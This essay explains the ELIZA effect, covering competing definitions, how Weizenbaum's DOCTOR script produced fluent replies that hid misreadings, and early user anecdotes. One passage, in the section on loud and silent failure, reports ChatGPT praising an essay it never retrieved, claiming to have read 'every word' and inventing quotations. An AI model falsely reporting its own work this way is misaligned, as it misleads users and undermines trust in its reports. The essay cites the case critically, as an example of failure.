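# The ELIZA effect: how fluent replies can hide a machine's misunderstanding

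## What the ELIZA effect is, and the question about fluency

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a computer program with more understanding than it has because of the words it produces. It is named after ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Using a file of rules called DOCTOR, it could hold a typed conversation like a psychotherapist. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) includes a sample session in which the user types about a boyfriend, "He says I'm depressed much of the time", and the program replies, "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED". One stored rule kept only the words after "I'm", and another copied "depressed" into a ready-made line of sympathy. The program had no information about depression or boyfriends.

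The reply suits the moment so well that a small mistake in it is easy to miss. The user had reported a boyfriend's opinion, and the reply presented it as fact. A human listener might have asked whether the boyfriend was right. The user's next line began "It's true", which confirmed the opinion, and the session continued. The transcript doesn't show whether the user noticed the mistake. A misinterpretation occurs when a system acts on a meaning other than the one the user intended, and it is not always resolved this easily.

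### Two definitions

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the narrow definition of the ELIZA effect in a preface to the 1995 book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*. He defined it as people's susceptibility "to read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols", especially words, that computers put together. His deliberately trivial example is a person who thinks a cash machine is grateful for a deposit slip because its screen shows "THANK YOU". *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review* (Harkness, 2017) quotes the main passages.

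Hofstadter was mainly criticizing writing about AI research. People described one program as making an analogy between heat flowing through a metal bar and water flowing through a pipe. The program actually received a short list of assertions such as "Liquid (water)", in which "water" was a meaningless token that looked like an English word. Hofstadter complained that descriptions like this one misled experienced writers on AI, and that the researchers, who benefited from the confusion, left their wording vague. So the effect in this sense doesn't require a naive user or a conversation.

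Sherry Turkle, a sociologist who taught alongside Weizenbaum, uses the term more broadly. Her definition, quoted in Boing Boing's *Eliza* (2011), covers projecting feelings onto objects and the tendency "to treat things as though they were people". That article credits Turkle with the name, while *Noosemia* (2025), a paper on how people attribute intentions to generative AI, credits Hofstadter. Hofstadter's own preface describes the illusion as "generally known as" the Eliza effect, which suggests that the phrase was already in use.

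Turkle's definition also covers things that produce no sentences. *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (Turkle, 2007) discusses ELIZA together with the Tamagotchi, a toy creature on a tiny screen that children fed and nursed, and Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. Researchers spent half an hour showing children Cog's inner workings, including the instructions scrolling on a monitor, and within minutes the children were again treating the robot as a playmate. The children need not have held any false belief to meet Turkle's definition, whereas Hofstadter's requires an error ("than is warranted"). Hofstadter's narrower definition is the better one when the worry is that a machine has misread someone, because the error is what matters in that case.

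### Four reactions under one name

Even in discussions of ELIZA alone, the name covers at least four reactions.

People can take the program for a human being, and they can feel understood by it, but either can happen without the other. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper, which Bilofsky reprinted in *ELIZA* (1981), a manual for a home-computer version, mentions subjects who were very hard to convince that the program was not human. Weizenbaum also thought the psychiatric setting helped speakers keep their "sense of being heard and understood", which they could feel without believing that a person was replying. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 2.2*, retells a much-embroidered story about a vice president who types to ELIZA, believing that an employee is answering, and ends up typing "This is ridiculous". True or not, the story shows how someone could take the program for human and not feel understood at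 all.

A person may also confide in the program. Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew it was a machine, wanted privacy with it, as Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, recounts. It is tempting to conclude that people who confide must believe the machine understands. Turkle denies this: the students' trust in ELIZA reflected their distrust of the people who *would* have understood, and the program served them as something like an interactive diary. (Turkle later allowed that this may have underestimated the bond.)

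The reaction that matters most here is failing to notice that the program misread you, and it can happen without any of the others. Someone who regards a chatbot as plain software, feels nothing towards it and wants only a train time can still miss that the reply gives Saturday's timetable instead of Friday's. Evidence for one reaction is therefore not evidence for another. A test in which judges mistake a program for a person doesn't show whether they would notice it answering the wrong question, and a user who tells a machine their life story may still notice every clumsy reply.

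### Loud and silent failure

A command line is a window where a user types instructions to a computer as text. If the user types "grpe" instead of the command "grep", the computer runs nothing and prints "command not found". This is a loud failure, because the user can see that something went wrong. Now suppose someone with a tub of chicken stock in the freezer asks a chatbot how long chicken stock keeps, and it politely replies "three to four days", which is about right for the refrigerator but not for the freezer. This is a silent failure, because the reply looks just like a correct one, and the person throws away good stock.

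The command line has the easier job because it accepts a fixed list of words and can check any input against that list. Even so, it sometimes fails silently, since a typo that spells another valid command will run like any other.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe a documented case of silent failure. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent, and gave it a link to one. ChatGPT retrieved none of the text but still called the essay "a stunning piece". When Guinzburg later asked whether it was really reading the essays, it answered yes, "every word", and included quotations that Guinzburg had never written. A command that cannot open a file prints an error, but ChatGPT responded to a similar fault with praise. Guinzburg was well placed to catch this, having written the essays,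 but few users would be. The fault was in fetching the text, and ChatGPT's replies show no sign that it misread the request, so this was a silent failure but not a misinterpretation.

When the two coincide, the result is close to what *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) calls an undetected misunderstanding, in which the listener reconstructs a meaning other than the speaker's and neither party notices. Abbaschian draws on nine fields of research to classify eleven mechanisms of misunderstanding. Eight mainly create the divergence, two mainly enlarge an existing one, and one governs whether anybody detects and repairs it. The classification is a proposal and not a measurement, but it draws a distinction that discussions of the ELIZA effect tend to blur, since the cause of a system's misreading may be unrelated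 to what keeps that misreading hidden.

Users can notice a failure without showing it. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model label 100,000 logged ChatGPT conversations. In 79% of those with a failure, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, which is what "invisible" means here. One common type is the "silent mismatch", a plausible response to a goal the user did not have, as in the chicken-stock case. Invisible failures include those where the user saw the mistake and closed the window, so the 79% is closer to an upper limit on the share of failures that users missed than to an estimate of it.

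### The question, and three properties that are easy to confuse

When a system misunderstands a person, does the person fail to notice because of the fluent wording, the learned ability behind the wording, or something else?

Fluency is the usual explanation for the ELIZA effect. *LLMorphism* (2026) describes a heuristic in which people treat anything that produces fluent, responsive language as though it had a mind, because for most of history only people produced open-ended, meaningful language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to seeing a face in a pattern that no face produced, and calls it linguistic pareidolia. Both papers explain why people believe in a mind, but the claim that fluent wording also hides particular mistakes from them needs separate evidence.

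Fluent wording is grammatical and sounds natural and apt, whether or not there is understanding behind it. Stone and Stojnić point out that ChatGPT's replies to Guinzburg were false but also coherent as discourse. They fitted the questions, drew contrasts and linked causes to effects.

Learned generalization is the ability, acquired from training data, to handle inputs that nobody wrote a rule for. It distinguishes a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue text, and usually trained further to follow instructions) from a list of templates. This ability could plausibly either reduce misunderstandings or make them harder to notice. It lets a model work out what a garbled request means, but it also lets the model arrive at a wrong meaning without a missing rule to expose the error.

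Always answering means returning a normal-looking output for every input, even when the system has nothing good to offer, with no error message or other sign of failure. A system that produces no language can do this too. For example, a spam filter sorts every message it receives, and when it puts a letter from the bank in the junk folder, it gives no sign of the mistake.

Modern chatbots tend to combine all three properties, so it is hard to tell which one is responsible by watching people use chatbots. Other systems have some of these properties without the others.

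| System | Fluency | Learned generalization | Always answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | No | No | No |
| Spam filter | No | Yes | Yes |
| ELIZA with the DOCTOR rules | Yes, within its templates | No | Yes, nearly |
| The calculating program in Weizenbaum's 1967 paper | Some | No | No |
| Modern chatbot | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

The calculating program was a later ELIZA that did sums from typed English. When no rule fitted, it could print "I DIDN'T UNDERSTAND YOU", and before working out the area of a ball it asked the user to confirm that the ball was a sphere. This was a clarifying question, which a system asks to settle what the user meant before it answers. Weizenbaum used much the same keyword technique in both programs but chose a different policy for cases where the program might not have understood.

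ELIZA was fluent and always answered, but it had no learned generalization. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which uses ELIZA to check its method for estimating the probability that various systems are conscious, notes that the program ran on fixed scripts and did not learn from natural language. If people overlooked ELIZA's misreadings, then learned generalization is not necessary for overlooking them. Because ELIZA was fluent and also always answered, it cannot show how much each contributed. Learned generalization may still add to the effect in systems that have it. *Noosemia* holds that people's response to generative models, which have a far wider range of behaviour, is distinct enough from their response to scripted programs to deserve its own name.

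The table includes the word "nearly" because one of the stock remarks DOCTOR printed when it found no keyword was "I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY". Taken literally, this accurately reported the program's failure to understand, but coming from a therapist it sounds like an invitation to say more.

### Two factors outside the system

That line shows the influence of the role in which people cast a program. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist may appear to know almost nothing. In his 1966 example, a patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the doctor has a purpose in asking. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes a later interview in which Weizenbaum gave a similar example about the San Francisco fishing fleet, but warns against taking that after-the-fact account as the whole story of why ELIZA existed. Wardrip-Fruin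 adds that ELIZA had other scripts and that none became nearly as well known as DOCTOR. This fits the idea that the role was responsible for much of the effect, though DOCTOR was also cleverly written, and a script's fame is a poor measure of how often people failed to notice the program's misunderstandings.

The other factor is the user's own interpretation. Speakers credit their partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning, which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". Wardrip-Fruin describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked unseen counsellors yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The students didn't know that the counsellors answered at random. They made coherent advice out of the answers and explained away contradictions, for instance by supposing that a counsellor had changed their mind after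 learning more. They did this with one-word answers that had little or no fluency, though their belief that they were dealing with counsellors also helped.

Users can also do too little to correct misunderstandings. Abbaschian reports that in ordinary conversation somebody starts to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes, and that people are less likely to do so when they know the other party is artificial. A misreading may therefore survive because the person did not question it, regardless of how the reply was worded.

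### What each kind of evidence can settle

Program code and transcripts can show how a reply was produced and, where the user's meaning is plain, that the program misread it, but they don't show what the user believed. Anecdotes and observation can show that a reaction happens, which is sometimes enough for an argument, but not how common it is or what causes it.

To establish causes, researchers need controlled experiments in which they change the wording or the label on the system and keep everything else the same. The choice of measure matters as much as the controls. A Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation, measures whether people take a program for a human. To measure whether people notice when a program misreads them, researchers have to include a misreading deliberately.

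Tests of language models can measure how often a model picks the wrong meaning and how often it asks first, but with no user present, they cannot show whether anyone would have noticed the mistake. Conversation logs provide numbers from real users, but they show a user's intention only as far as the user typed it, and the person or model labeling the log has to guess the rest. Researchers can also survey people about their misunderstandings with chatbots, though people cannot report the ones they never noticed.

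## How ELIZA produced its replies and hid its misunderstandings

Weizenbaum's 1966 paper describes ELIZA's algorithm step by step and prints the whole DOCTOR script, so anyone can follow how the program produced its replies. The paper leaves out the program code, which seemed lost until the researcher Jeff Shrager and an MIT archivist found a printout among Weizenbaum's papers in 2021. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, ran that code on an emulator of the original IBM computer and typed in the conversation from the 1966 paper. The replies matched the published ones at all but two points, where the script needed features that this early version of the program lacked.

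The published conversation shows what the program did with certain sentences, but hardly anything about how users took the replies. Shrager (2021), in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, thinks Weizenbaum almost certainly constructed the conversation for the paper, or at least heavily edited a real one.

### From keyword to reply

A script is a list of keywords, each with its own rules. It is data, separate from the program, so the same program could run scripts in German and Welsh. The largest script Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 had about fifty keywords.

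When the user finishes typing, the program reads the text from left to right and looks up each word, finding no entry for most of them. It immediately swaps some words so that it can reuse the user's phrases in a reply: "I" becomes "you", "my" becomes "your" and "you" becomes "I". It adds keywords that have their own rules to a stack of candidates.

The script's author can rank keywords, and the program responds to the highest-ranked one. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me". If the program acted on "I", the first keyword, it would print something like "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Because "everybody" has a higher rank, it replies "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum reasoned that people who talk about "everybody" or "always" usually have a particular person or event in mind. He conceded that such rules meant the script contained some information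 about the world. But the script's author had made this guess about people in advance, and the program applied it to every occurrence of "everybody".

When the program reaches a comma or a period, it also deletes everything after the mark if it has already found a keyword, and everything before the mark if it hasn't. It therefore never works on more than one phrase or sentence. When the user in the published conversation types "I need some help, that much seems certain", the program deletes the last four words before picking a reply.

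The word "but" cuts the text in the same way. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) point out that the 1966 paper doesn't mention this, but it is in the recovered code and explains one of the best moments in the transcript. The user types "You are not very aggressive but I think you don't want me to notice ...", and the program replies "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM NOT VERY AGGRESSIVE". The reply reads like a therapist calmly declining a provocation, although the program had deleted everything from "but" onward.

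Next comes the matching. Weizenbaum's example is the sentence "It seems that you hate me", and the rule is a template:

(0 YOU 0 ME)

A 0 stands for any number of words, including none. The template cuts the sentence into four pieces: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". Weizenbaum calls this a decomposition rule. A second template, the reassembly rule, builds the reply:

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

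Given "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA can apply the template (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 matches any number of words. This splits the sentence into four pieces: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". In the reply rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), the 3 stands for the third piece, so the program prints "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU". It discards "It seems that" and copies "hate" without any information about hatred. It would treat "bore" or "owe" the same way. If the second 0 were a 1, the template would accept exactly one word there and would fail on "It seems you hate and love me".

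That is the simplified version from the body of the paper. The printed DOCTOR script swaps the pronouns before matching begins, so the rule looks for "I" followed later by "you". It has seven reassembly rules, which the program uses in turn. Someone who typed the same sentence twice would get "WHY DO YOU THINK I HATE YOU" and then "YOU LIKE TO THINK I HATE YOU - DON'T YOU". The rotation needs only a counter, but it keeps the program from repeating itself, and repetition is one of the easiest ways to spot a machine.

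If the first template under a keyword doesn't match the user's sentence, the program tries the next. Weizenbaum advises script authors to end the list with a template that accepts any sentence containing the keyword, since it "is bound to succeed". With such a list, the program will nearly always find a reply once it has found a keyword, whether or not any rule suits what the user meant.

### When there is no keyword

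DOCTOR has four stock remarks for sentences that contain no keyword, including "PLEASE GO ON" and "WHAT DOES THAT SUGGEST TO YOU". Weizenbaum calls them content-free, meaning that they fit after almost anything.

More impressively, the program sometimes returns to something the user said earlier. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program makes a second reply from that sentence and stores it for later. Early in the published conversation, the user types that "my boyfriend made me come here". Twelve exchanges later, the talk has moved to the user's father, and the user types only "Bullies". The program finds no keyword, so it prints the stored reply, "DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH THE FACT THAT YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU ...", and seems to have connected the bullies with the boyfriend.

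The 1966 paper explains when ELIZA prints a stored remark only by "a certain counting mechanism". In the recovered code, Shrager found a counter that runs from 1 to 4 and starts again. If the counter is at 4 when the user enters a sentence without a keyword, the program prints the oldest stored remark. The paper also attributes the choice of wording to chance, but Hay reports in *A Certain Counting Mechanism* that it depends on a number computed from the last word of the sentence the program stored.

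The philosopher Peter Millican was suspicious of this reply. In correspondence reproduced on ELIZAGEN, a website on ELIZA's history, he noted that its wording comes last of the four in the script's list, although it would have to come first for the dialogue to work. He took this as evidence that Weizenbaum had "cheated" to make the dialogue more impressive. The rerun on the original code counts against that, because its replies differed from the published ones at two points, and the line about the boyfriend was not one of them. The program could print the line, but the insight about bullies came from the reader.

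Weizenbaum admitted in the 1967 paper that, apart from that last reply, any continuity readers saw in the conversation was "entirely illusionary", because every other reply responded only to the sentence just before it.

DOCTOR did not use the answers to its questions to work out what users meant. For example, it replied to "Men are all alike" with "IN WHAT WAY", which looks like a clarifying question. When the user explained that men were "always bugging us", the program started afresh, found the keyword "always", and asked for a specific example, regardless of what the user had meant by "alike".

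### Misreadings that still sound apt

Weizenbaum explains ELIZA's method by imagining a foreigner with little English but a good ear. The foreigner hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am" and, wanting to seem interested, replies "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" Anything of the form "I am BLAH" can become "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH means.

Suppose a user types that her sister is a monster, then takes it back by typing "I am joking". The rule keeps "joking" and returns "How long have you been joking?" The program has misinterpreted her, because she was withdrawing one remark, not describing an ongoing condition. The reply still sounds fine, partly because most words that can follow "I am" can also follow "have you been", so the rule seldom produces a broken sentence. The question also has a sensible reading, since a therapist might wonder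 about a patient who makes savage remarks about a sister and then calls them jokes. The user can find that meaning in the reply without any help from the program.

The printed DOCTOR script has four replies for this pattern. Applied by hand to "I am joking", the first gives "IS IT BECAUSE YOU ARE JOKING THAT YOU CAME TO ME", which also sounds like a sensible reply. The fourth gives "DO YOU ENJOY BEING JOKING", which doesn't. The misreading is the same each time, and how well the reply hides it depends on which template is next in turn.

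A fluent reply hides a misunderstanding only if the user can also find some way to make sense of it. One DOCTOR rule looks for "you are", then any words, then "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick". It was written for sentences like "I am very depressed". But "any words" can include "not", so under the printed rules a user who typed "I am not depressed" would read "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED". This reply is as fluent as the one about the boyfriend's opinion and comes from the same template, but the user could hardly miss the mistake, because the reply contradicts what they have just typed.

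At other times, ELIZA's replies were ungrammatical. When Lane and colleagues typed "your foot itches" into the restored program, it printed "WHY ARE YOU CONCERNED OVER MY FOOT ITCHES". The template needed a noun phrase for something the user might be concerned about, but the program inserted a whole clause.

The program could not learn from such failures. A person had to notice the misreading, find its cause and type the correction. Weizenbaum named the program after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a duchess, because a "teacher" could keep improving its language by editing its rules. Lane and colleagues found a working mode, barely mentioned in the 1966 paper, in which typing a plus sign makes the program print "PLEASE INSTRUCT ME" and accept new rules. In their demonstration, someone adds a rule for "hi" and then types "hi to all my friends". The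 program ignores the greeting and prints "YOUR FRIENDS", because "my" has a higher rank than the new keyword. The person then raises the rank of "hi" to 9, and the next attempt works.

### Why a psychotherapist

Weizenbaum's boat-ride example explains why ELIZA played a psychiatrist. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the doctor has a purpose in asking. In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum stresses that this assumption is "made by the speaker", and that whether it is realistic "is an altogether separate question". The assumption has the same effect either way. The role also helped the programmer, because the program needed no store of facts about the world.

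The boat ride example is about psychiatrists, and the printed DOCTOR script doesn't mention boats. By its rules, "I went for a long boat ride" would match only the last template under "I", and the first reply would be "YOU SAY YOU WENT FOR A LONG BOAT RIDE". That reply would be odd from a friend, but it is close to normal practice for a Rogerian therapist, the kind DOCTOR imitated. Rogerians, followers of the psychologist Carl Rogers, aimed to reflect patients' own statements back to them.

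The role also lets the program avoid making claims. Of the fifteen replies in the 1966 conversation, eleven are questions, one asks the user to say more about the family, and two repeat the user's own words. Only one is a statement of the program's own, the line of sympathy that took the boyfriend's opinion for a fact. A question can rest on a mistake too, but the mistake is much harder to notice than in a statement. If Weizenbaum had made ELIZA a travel agent, it would have had to give departure times, which the user could have checked.

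It was a fragile arrangement. Weizenbaum remarked in 1967 on how quickly the replies deteriorated once the user stopped acting as a patient.

Years later Weizenbaum defended the trick. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* quotes an interview in which he compared ELIZA to guests at a cocktail party, who keep a conversation going by giving suitable answers to things they haven't really followed. He said this is necessary because nobody can probe every remark to the limit, and "It's not cheating." That is a fair account of people, but a guest who stops following usually knows it and can ask when something important comes up. DOCTOR could tell an important remark from small talk only by the ranks in its script.

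### From concealing to revealing

In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum named "the concealment of its lack of understanding" as one of ELIZA's principal objectives up to then. In his 1967 paper, he wrote that DOCTOR was meant to keep the conversation going, even if that meant concealing its own misunderstandings. He added that people also do this out of politeness, but that "we cannot afford to elevate this occasional tactic to a universal strategy".

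Weizenbaum gave practical reasons for changing course before he gave moral ones. A program can improve its grasp of what someone means only if that person supplies the missing information, and people won't supply it unless they know something is missing. He therefore held that any useful program of this kind "must reveal its misunderstanding". The test of understanding he proposed in 1966 also required more than conversation, because a listener had to "draw valid conclusions" from what it heard. He imagined a better ELIZA that would hear someone say they were unmarried, later hear them mention a wife, and infer that the person was widowed, divorced or confused, whereas the existing program discarded nearly everything it read.

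A program that interprets better isn't necessarily more open about its guesses. The 1967 paper shows a DOCTOR script that could keep track of a topic. When the user answers "Maybe" to "IS THAT THE REAL REASON", the program treats the word as a no and asks for a better reason. A few lines later, during talk of headaches, it treats "Maybe" as a yes. Both guesses are reasonable, and probably better than the old script's would have been, but the program doesn't check either with the user.

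The same paper presents the calculating version of ELIZA, which could also remember its results. Its demonstration script needed only about a dozen keywords. The user first types geometric rules in English, for example that the area of a circle is pi times the radius squared and the area of a sphere is pi times the diameter squared. The user then says that the radius of a ball is 10 and asks for the ball's area.

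The program has formulas for circles, spheres and squares, but no information on what a ball is. It prints "THE ASSUMPTION THAT BALL IS CIRCLE IS CONSISTENT" and asks whether to go on. When the user types no, it proposes that the ball is a sphere and an object. The user types yes, and the program prints 1256.6359.

Without the question, the program would have gone ahead with the circle and printed about 314.16, a quarter of the right answer. (It does print 314.15899 a moment later for a dish of the same radius, after the user confirms that the dish is a circle.) The wrong figure would have looked plausible, so a user who had not worked out the area would have had no reason to doubt it.

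The program asked a question only when a word had no settled meaning in the conversation so far. When the user asked for the ball's diameter, it printed 20 immediately, because it had stored that a ball is an object and had a rule for the diameter of objects. It also gave the area of a globe without a question, because the user had already typed that a globe is a sphere and a sphere is an object.

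ELIZA's failures could also be obvious. The user teaches it some German, defining "wieviel ist" as "what is". Then the user types "wieviel is", without the t, and the program prints "I DIDN'T UNDERSTAND YOU". The user apologizes in German, repeats the question with "IST" in capitals, and gets the right answer, 900.

Weizenbaum compared the calculating script and DOCTOR on the sentence "Let me try to define what the call of the sea means". The sentence contains five of the calculating script's keywords, yet that script would reply that it didn't understand. Weizenbaum wrote that DOCTOR could perhaps understand it. That is generous, because the printed DOCTOR script, worked through by hand, finds the keyword "what" and replies "WHY DO YOU ASK", though the user has not asked anything. (ELIZA couldn't check for a question mark, because the MIT system treated a typed one as an instruction to delete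 the line.) Both scripts fail on the sentence, but the calculating script prints an error, while a patient might still take DOCTOR's reply as a therapist's nudge towards self-examination.

Another script in the 1967 paper, which the MIT educator Edwin Taylor wrote to quiz students about synchronizing distant clocks, also checks its interpretation. It restates the student's plan to use two signals and asks, "IS MY UNDERSTANDING ON THIS POINT CORRECT". Evidently, script writers could make ELIZA-type programs check an interpretation before going on.

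### How far concealment was a choice

DOCTOR hid its misreadings without any learned generalization. The calculating script, from the same family, also wrote passable English and ended the session with "YOU'RE QUITE WELCOME, COME AGAIN". So a program could write polite sentences without having to hide its misunderstandings.

It would be too quick to say that Weizenbaum could simply have switched the bluffing off, because DOCTOR's failures come in two kinds.

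In the first, the program finds no keyword. It can detect this perfectly well, since that is what sends it to the stock remarks. To make these failures loud, Weizenbaum only had to change four lines of data, so that the script printed something like "I DIDN'T UNDERSTAND YOU" in place of "PLEASE GO ON". Hiding them was a choice in the plainest sense. DOCTOR even contains honest lines. A user who types "deutsch" gets "I AM SORRY, I SPEAK ONLY ENGLISH", and "I DON'T UNDERSTAND THAT" sits among the replies for "am". (A user who types "yes" often enough will get "I UNDERSTAND".)

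In the second kind of misunderstanding, the program finds a keyword and applies a rule that doesn't suit the user's meaning, as with "I am joking". The program doesn't detect the error because the template matched. Changing the stock remarks wouldn't help in these cases, which produce the most specific and convincing replies. To reveal these misunderstandings, the scriptwriter has to foresee that a phrase may have several meanings and write a question to find out which one the user intends.

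The calculating script could check what a user meant because it dealt with so few things. A ball had to be one of a few shapes, and the program could offer them one at a time. Nobody could list in advance what people might mean when talking about their mothers. A DOCTOR script that checked every doubtful phrase would also have been exhausting to talk to, and would have lost the flow Weizenbaum wanted. He therefore chose to hide the program's misunderstandings, and he also designed how it would do so when it found no keyword. For mistaken matches, his choice was to put a program with such a weak grasp of language into an open-ended conversation in the first place.

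The comparison is also limited because the calculating program differed from DOCTOR in subject and memory as well as in policy. Berry and colleagues count at least five versions of ELIZA but have found no source code for the later ones, so the evidence for the calculating program's behaviour is a demonstration that Weizenbaum selected. The demonstration shows that a keyword program could ask questions and admit failure, but not how often this one silently misread other users. Some silent misreading seems likely, because any user who confirmed the wrong shape, or typed a sentence that matched a rule by accident, would have got a number that looked correct.

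### What Weizenbaum thought understanding was

In his 1967 paper, Weizenbaum argued that nobody ever fully understands anyone else, because that would mean sharing their whole life's experience. People understand one another "to within acceptable tolerances", and what is acceptable depends on the purpose. We feel understood, he wrote, when the other person asks questions that seem relevant to us and eventually answers our question or solves our problem. By that standard, he concluded that the programs in the paper had understood what they were being told.

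DOCTOR meets the first half of that standard and has nothing to offer for the second. It asks questions that seem relevant, but the user never brings it a problem with a checkable solution. The calculating script has to get the area right. If Weizenbaum's account of feeling understood is correct, then a program can earn half of the feeling by its questions alone, and the other half never gets tested unless the user needs a result. (His conclusion still looks too kind to DOCTOR, whose replies he had himself called the product of concealment a few pages earlier.)

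Weizenbaum also considered in the 1966 paper how long such a feeling lasts. He thought users do not defend it "against all odds". A strange reply may at first even improve their opinion of the partner, because they invent a clever reason for it. When the excuses become too many or contradict each other, the whole image can collapse, and users decide that the partner isn't so smart after all. The paper offers no measurements for this hypothesis, which predicts that exposing the program will usually take an accumulation of misreadings, or one that no excuse can cover.

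Weizenbaum's concern was not limited to chatbots. He noted that people were making more and more important decisions in response to computer output, and that whoever was responsible for a decision had to judge whether to believe "what the machine says". He thought that person was in much the same position as someone typing to ELIZA. If a few pages of rules could create the illusion of understanding, they might also create an illusion of judgment "deserving of credibility", and he added that "a certain danger lurks there". People can also trust a printed figure without good reason, so the ball that might have been a circle illustrates this danger better than the sympathetic therapist does.

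Weizenbaum was interested in how computers fool people before he wrote ELIZA. In a 1962 article called "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", he proposed, with some sarcasm, measuring an AI author's success by the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by the time they took to catch on. In his 1966 paper on ELIZA, he treated the subject as serious research. He asked how one could degrade the program's performance step by step until people stopped believing in it, and what part the instructions given at the start would play. An unpublished outline in his archive, quoted in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, proposed studying conversations in which people think the other party understands them, while "all that is understood is but a fragment". The outline never became a paper, and Weizenbaum never used ELIZA to run the experiments.

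## What early users did: anecdotes and observation

Weizenbaum never ran the experiments he had outlined, so the ELIZA effect is known largely through stories about a few people who used the program in the 1960s. The most famous is about his secretary.

### The secretary who wanted to be alone

In 1967, Weizenbaum published a four-sentence account of his secretary's conversation with ELIZA. She had watched him work on the program for a long time, and one day she asked to talk to it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine", he wrote. He watched her type a few sentences, then she turned to him and asked, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He took this as a sign of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding.

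Weizenbaum told the story again in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Berry and Ciston (2024), who belong to a group of researchers studying the original ELIZA, quote both versions. In the second, she no longer asks for permission, and her question to Weizenbaum is no longer in quotation marks. He also now infers that she knew ELIZA was a program, because she had watched for "many months" and therefore "surely knew". Anyone might make changes like these when retelling a story after nine years.

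Weizenbaum's conclusion changed more. In 1976 he used the secretary as an example of how deeply people became "emotionally involved with the computer" and how "unequivocally" they treated it as human. He added that a short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His account of the secretary doesn't support that claim, because a delusion is a false belief, and the only belief he attributes to her in either version, that she was typing to a machine, was true.

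Later writers have made the story stronger. The title of IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* refers to several people making demands, whereas Weizenbaum described one woman, his secretary, asking politely. Even *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023), a careful history of early research with ELIZA, mentions "some of his office workers" who wanted time alone with the program. The plural may have some basis, since Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* reports that other users refused to let Weizenbaum record their sessions because they considered them private. The same article quotes an MIT professor who was amazed at how many people failed to realize they were talking to a computer, though the secretary must have realized it.

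Weizenbaum's secretary may have wanted privacy with ELIZA because she was typing in front of her employer. Turkle's comparison of ELIZA to a diary fits, because people also want to be alone when they write one. Eisenmann and colleagues, crediting a suggestion by the sociologist Michael Lynch, note that ELIZA may have succeeded partly because users knew it was a machine and could count on a privacy that a therapist has to guarantee by professional rules. If so, the secretary had good reason to send Weizenbaum out of the room, since he, unlike ELIZA, could have understood what she typed. A reviewer of their paper suggested more simply that people might just have been having fun with ELIZA.

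*Beyond humanism*, a paper on relationships between people and chatbots, objects to describing the ELIZA effect as deception or delusion. That description implies that the user has temporarily forgotten that the partner is a computer. But most companion chatbots advertise that they are artificial, and people form relationships with them anyway. The objection works well against the 1976 version of the secretary story but less well against Hofstadter's definition, because someone can know that a program is a program and still overrate how much it understands.

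Weizenbaum didn't report what his secretary typed or what ELIZA answered, and perhaps couldn't, since he had left the room. The story is therefore no evidence of whether she overlooked a misinterpretation. It is decent evidence that a person may want to confide in something she knows is a program, but weak evidence that she felt understood.

### Who was she, and who typed the famous conversation?

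Many later writers have merged the secretary with the "young lady" in the conversation Weizenbaum printed, who tells ELIZA that her boyfriend made her come there. Berry and Ciston have been trying since 2021 to identify both women. They considered whether one or both were invented, or were composites of several users, because Weizenbaum liked to play a trick and then reveal it. They also copied out lists of the administrative and supporting staff of Project MAC, the MIT research program that ELIZA belonged to, because a secretary was most likely to be listed there.

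One informant, who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s, told Berry and Ciston that Weizenbaum's secretary had introduced the informant to ELIZA on a visit to MIT. The informant said that the secretary was the original young lady and that Weizenbaum joked about her use of the program. In August 2024 Berry and Ciston added that they now believed they knew the secretary's name "with a high degree of certainty" and were debating how to acknowledge her. So she was probably a real person. They treat it as clear that she used ELIZA, but their evidence is Weizenbaum's own paragraph from 1967.

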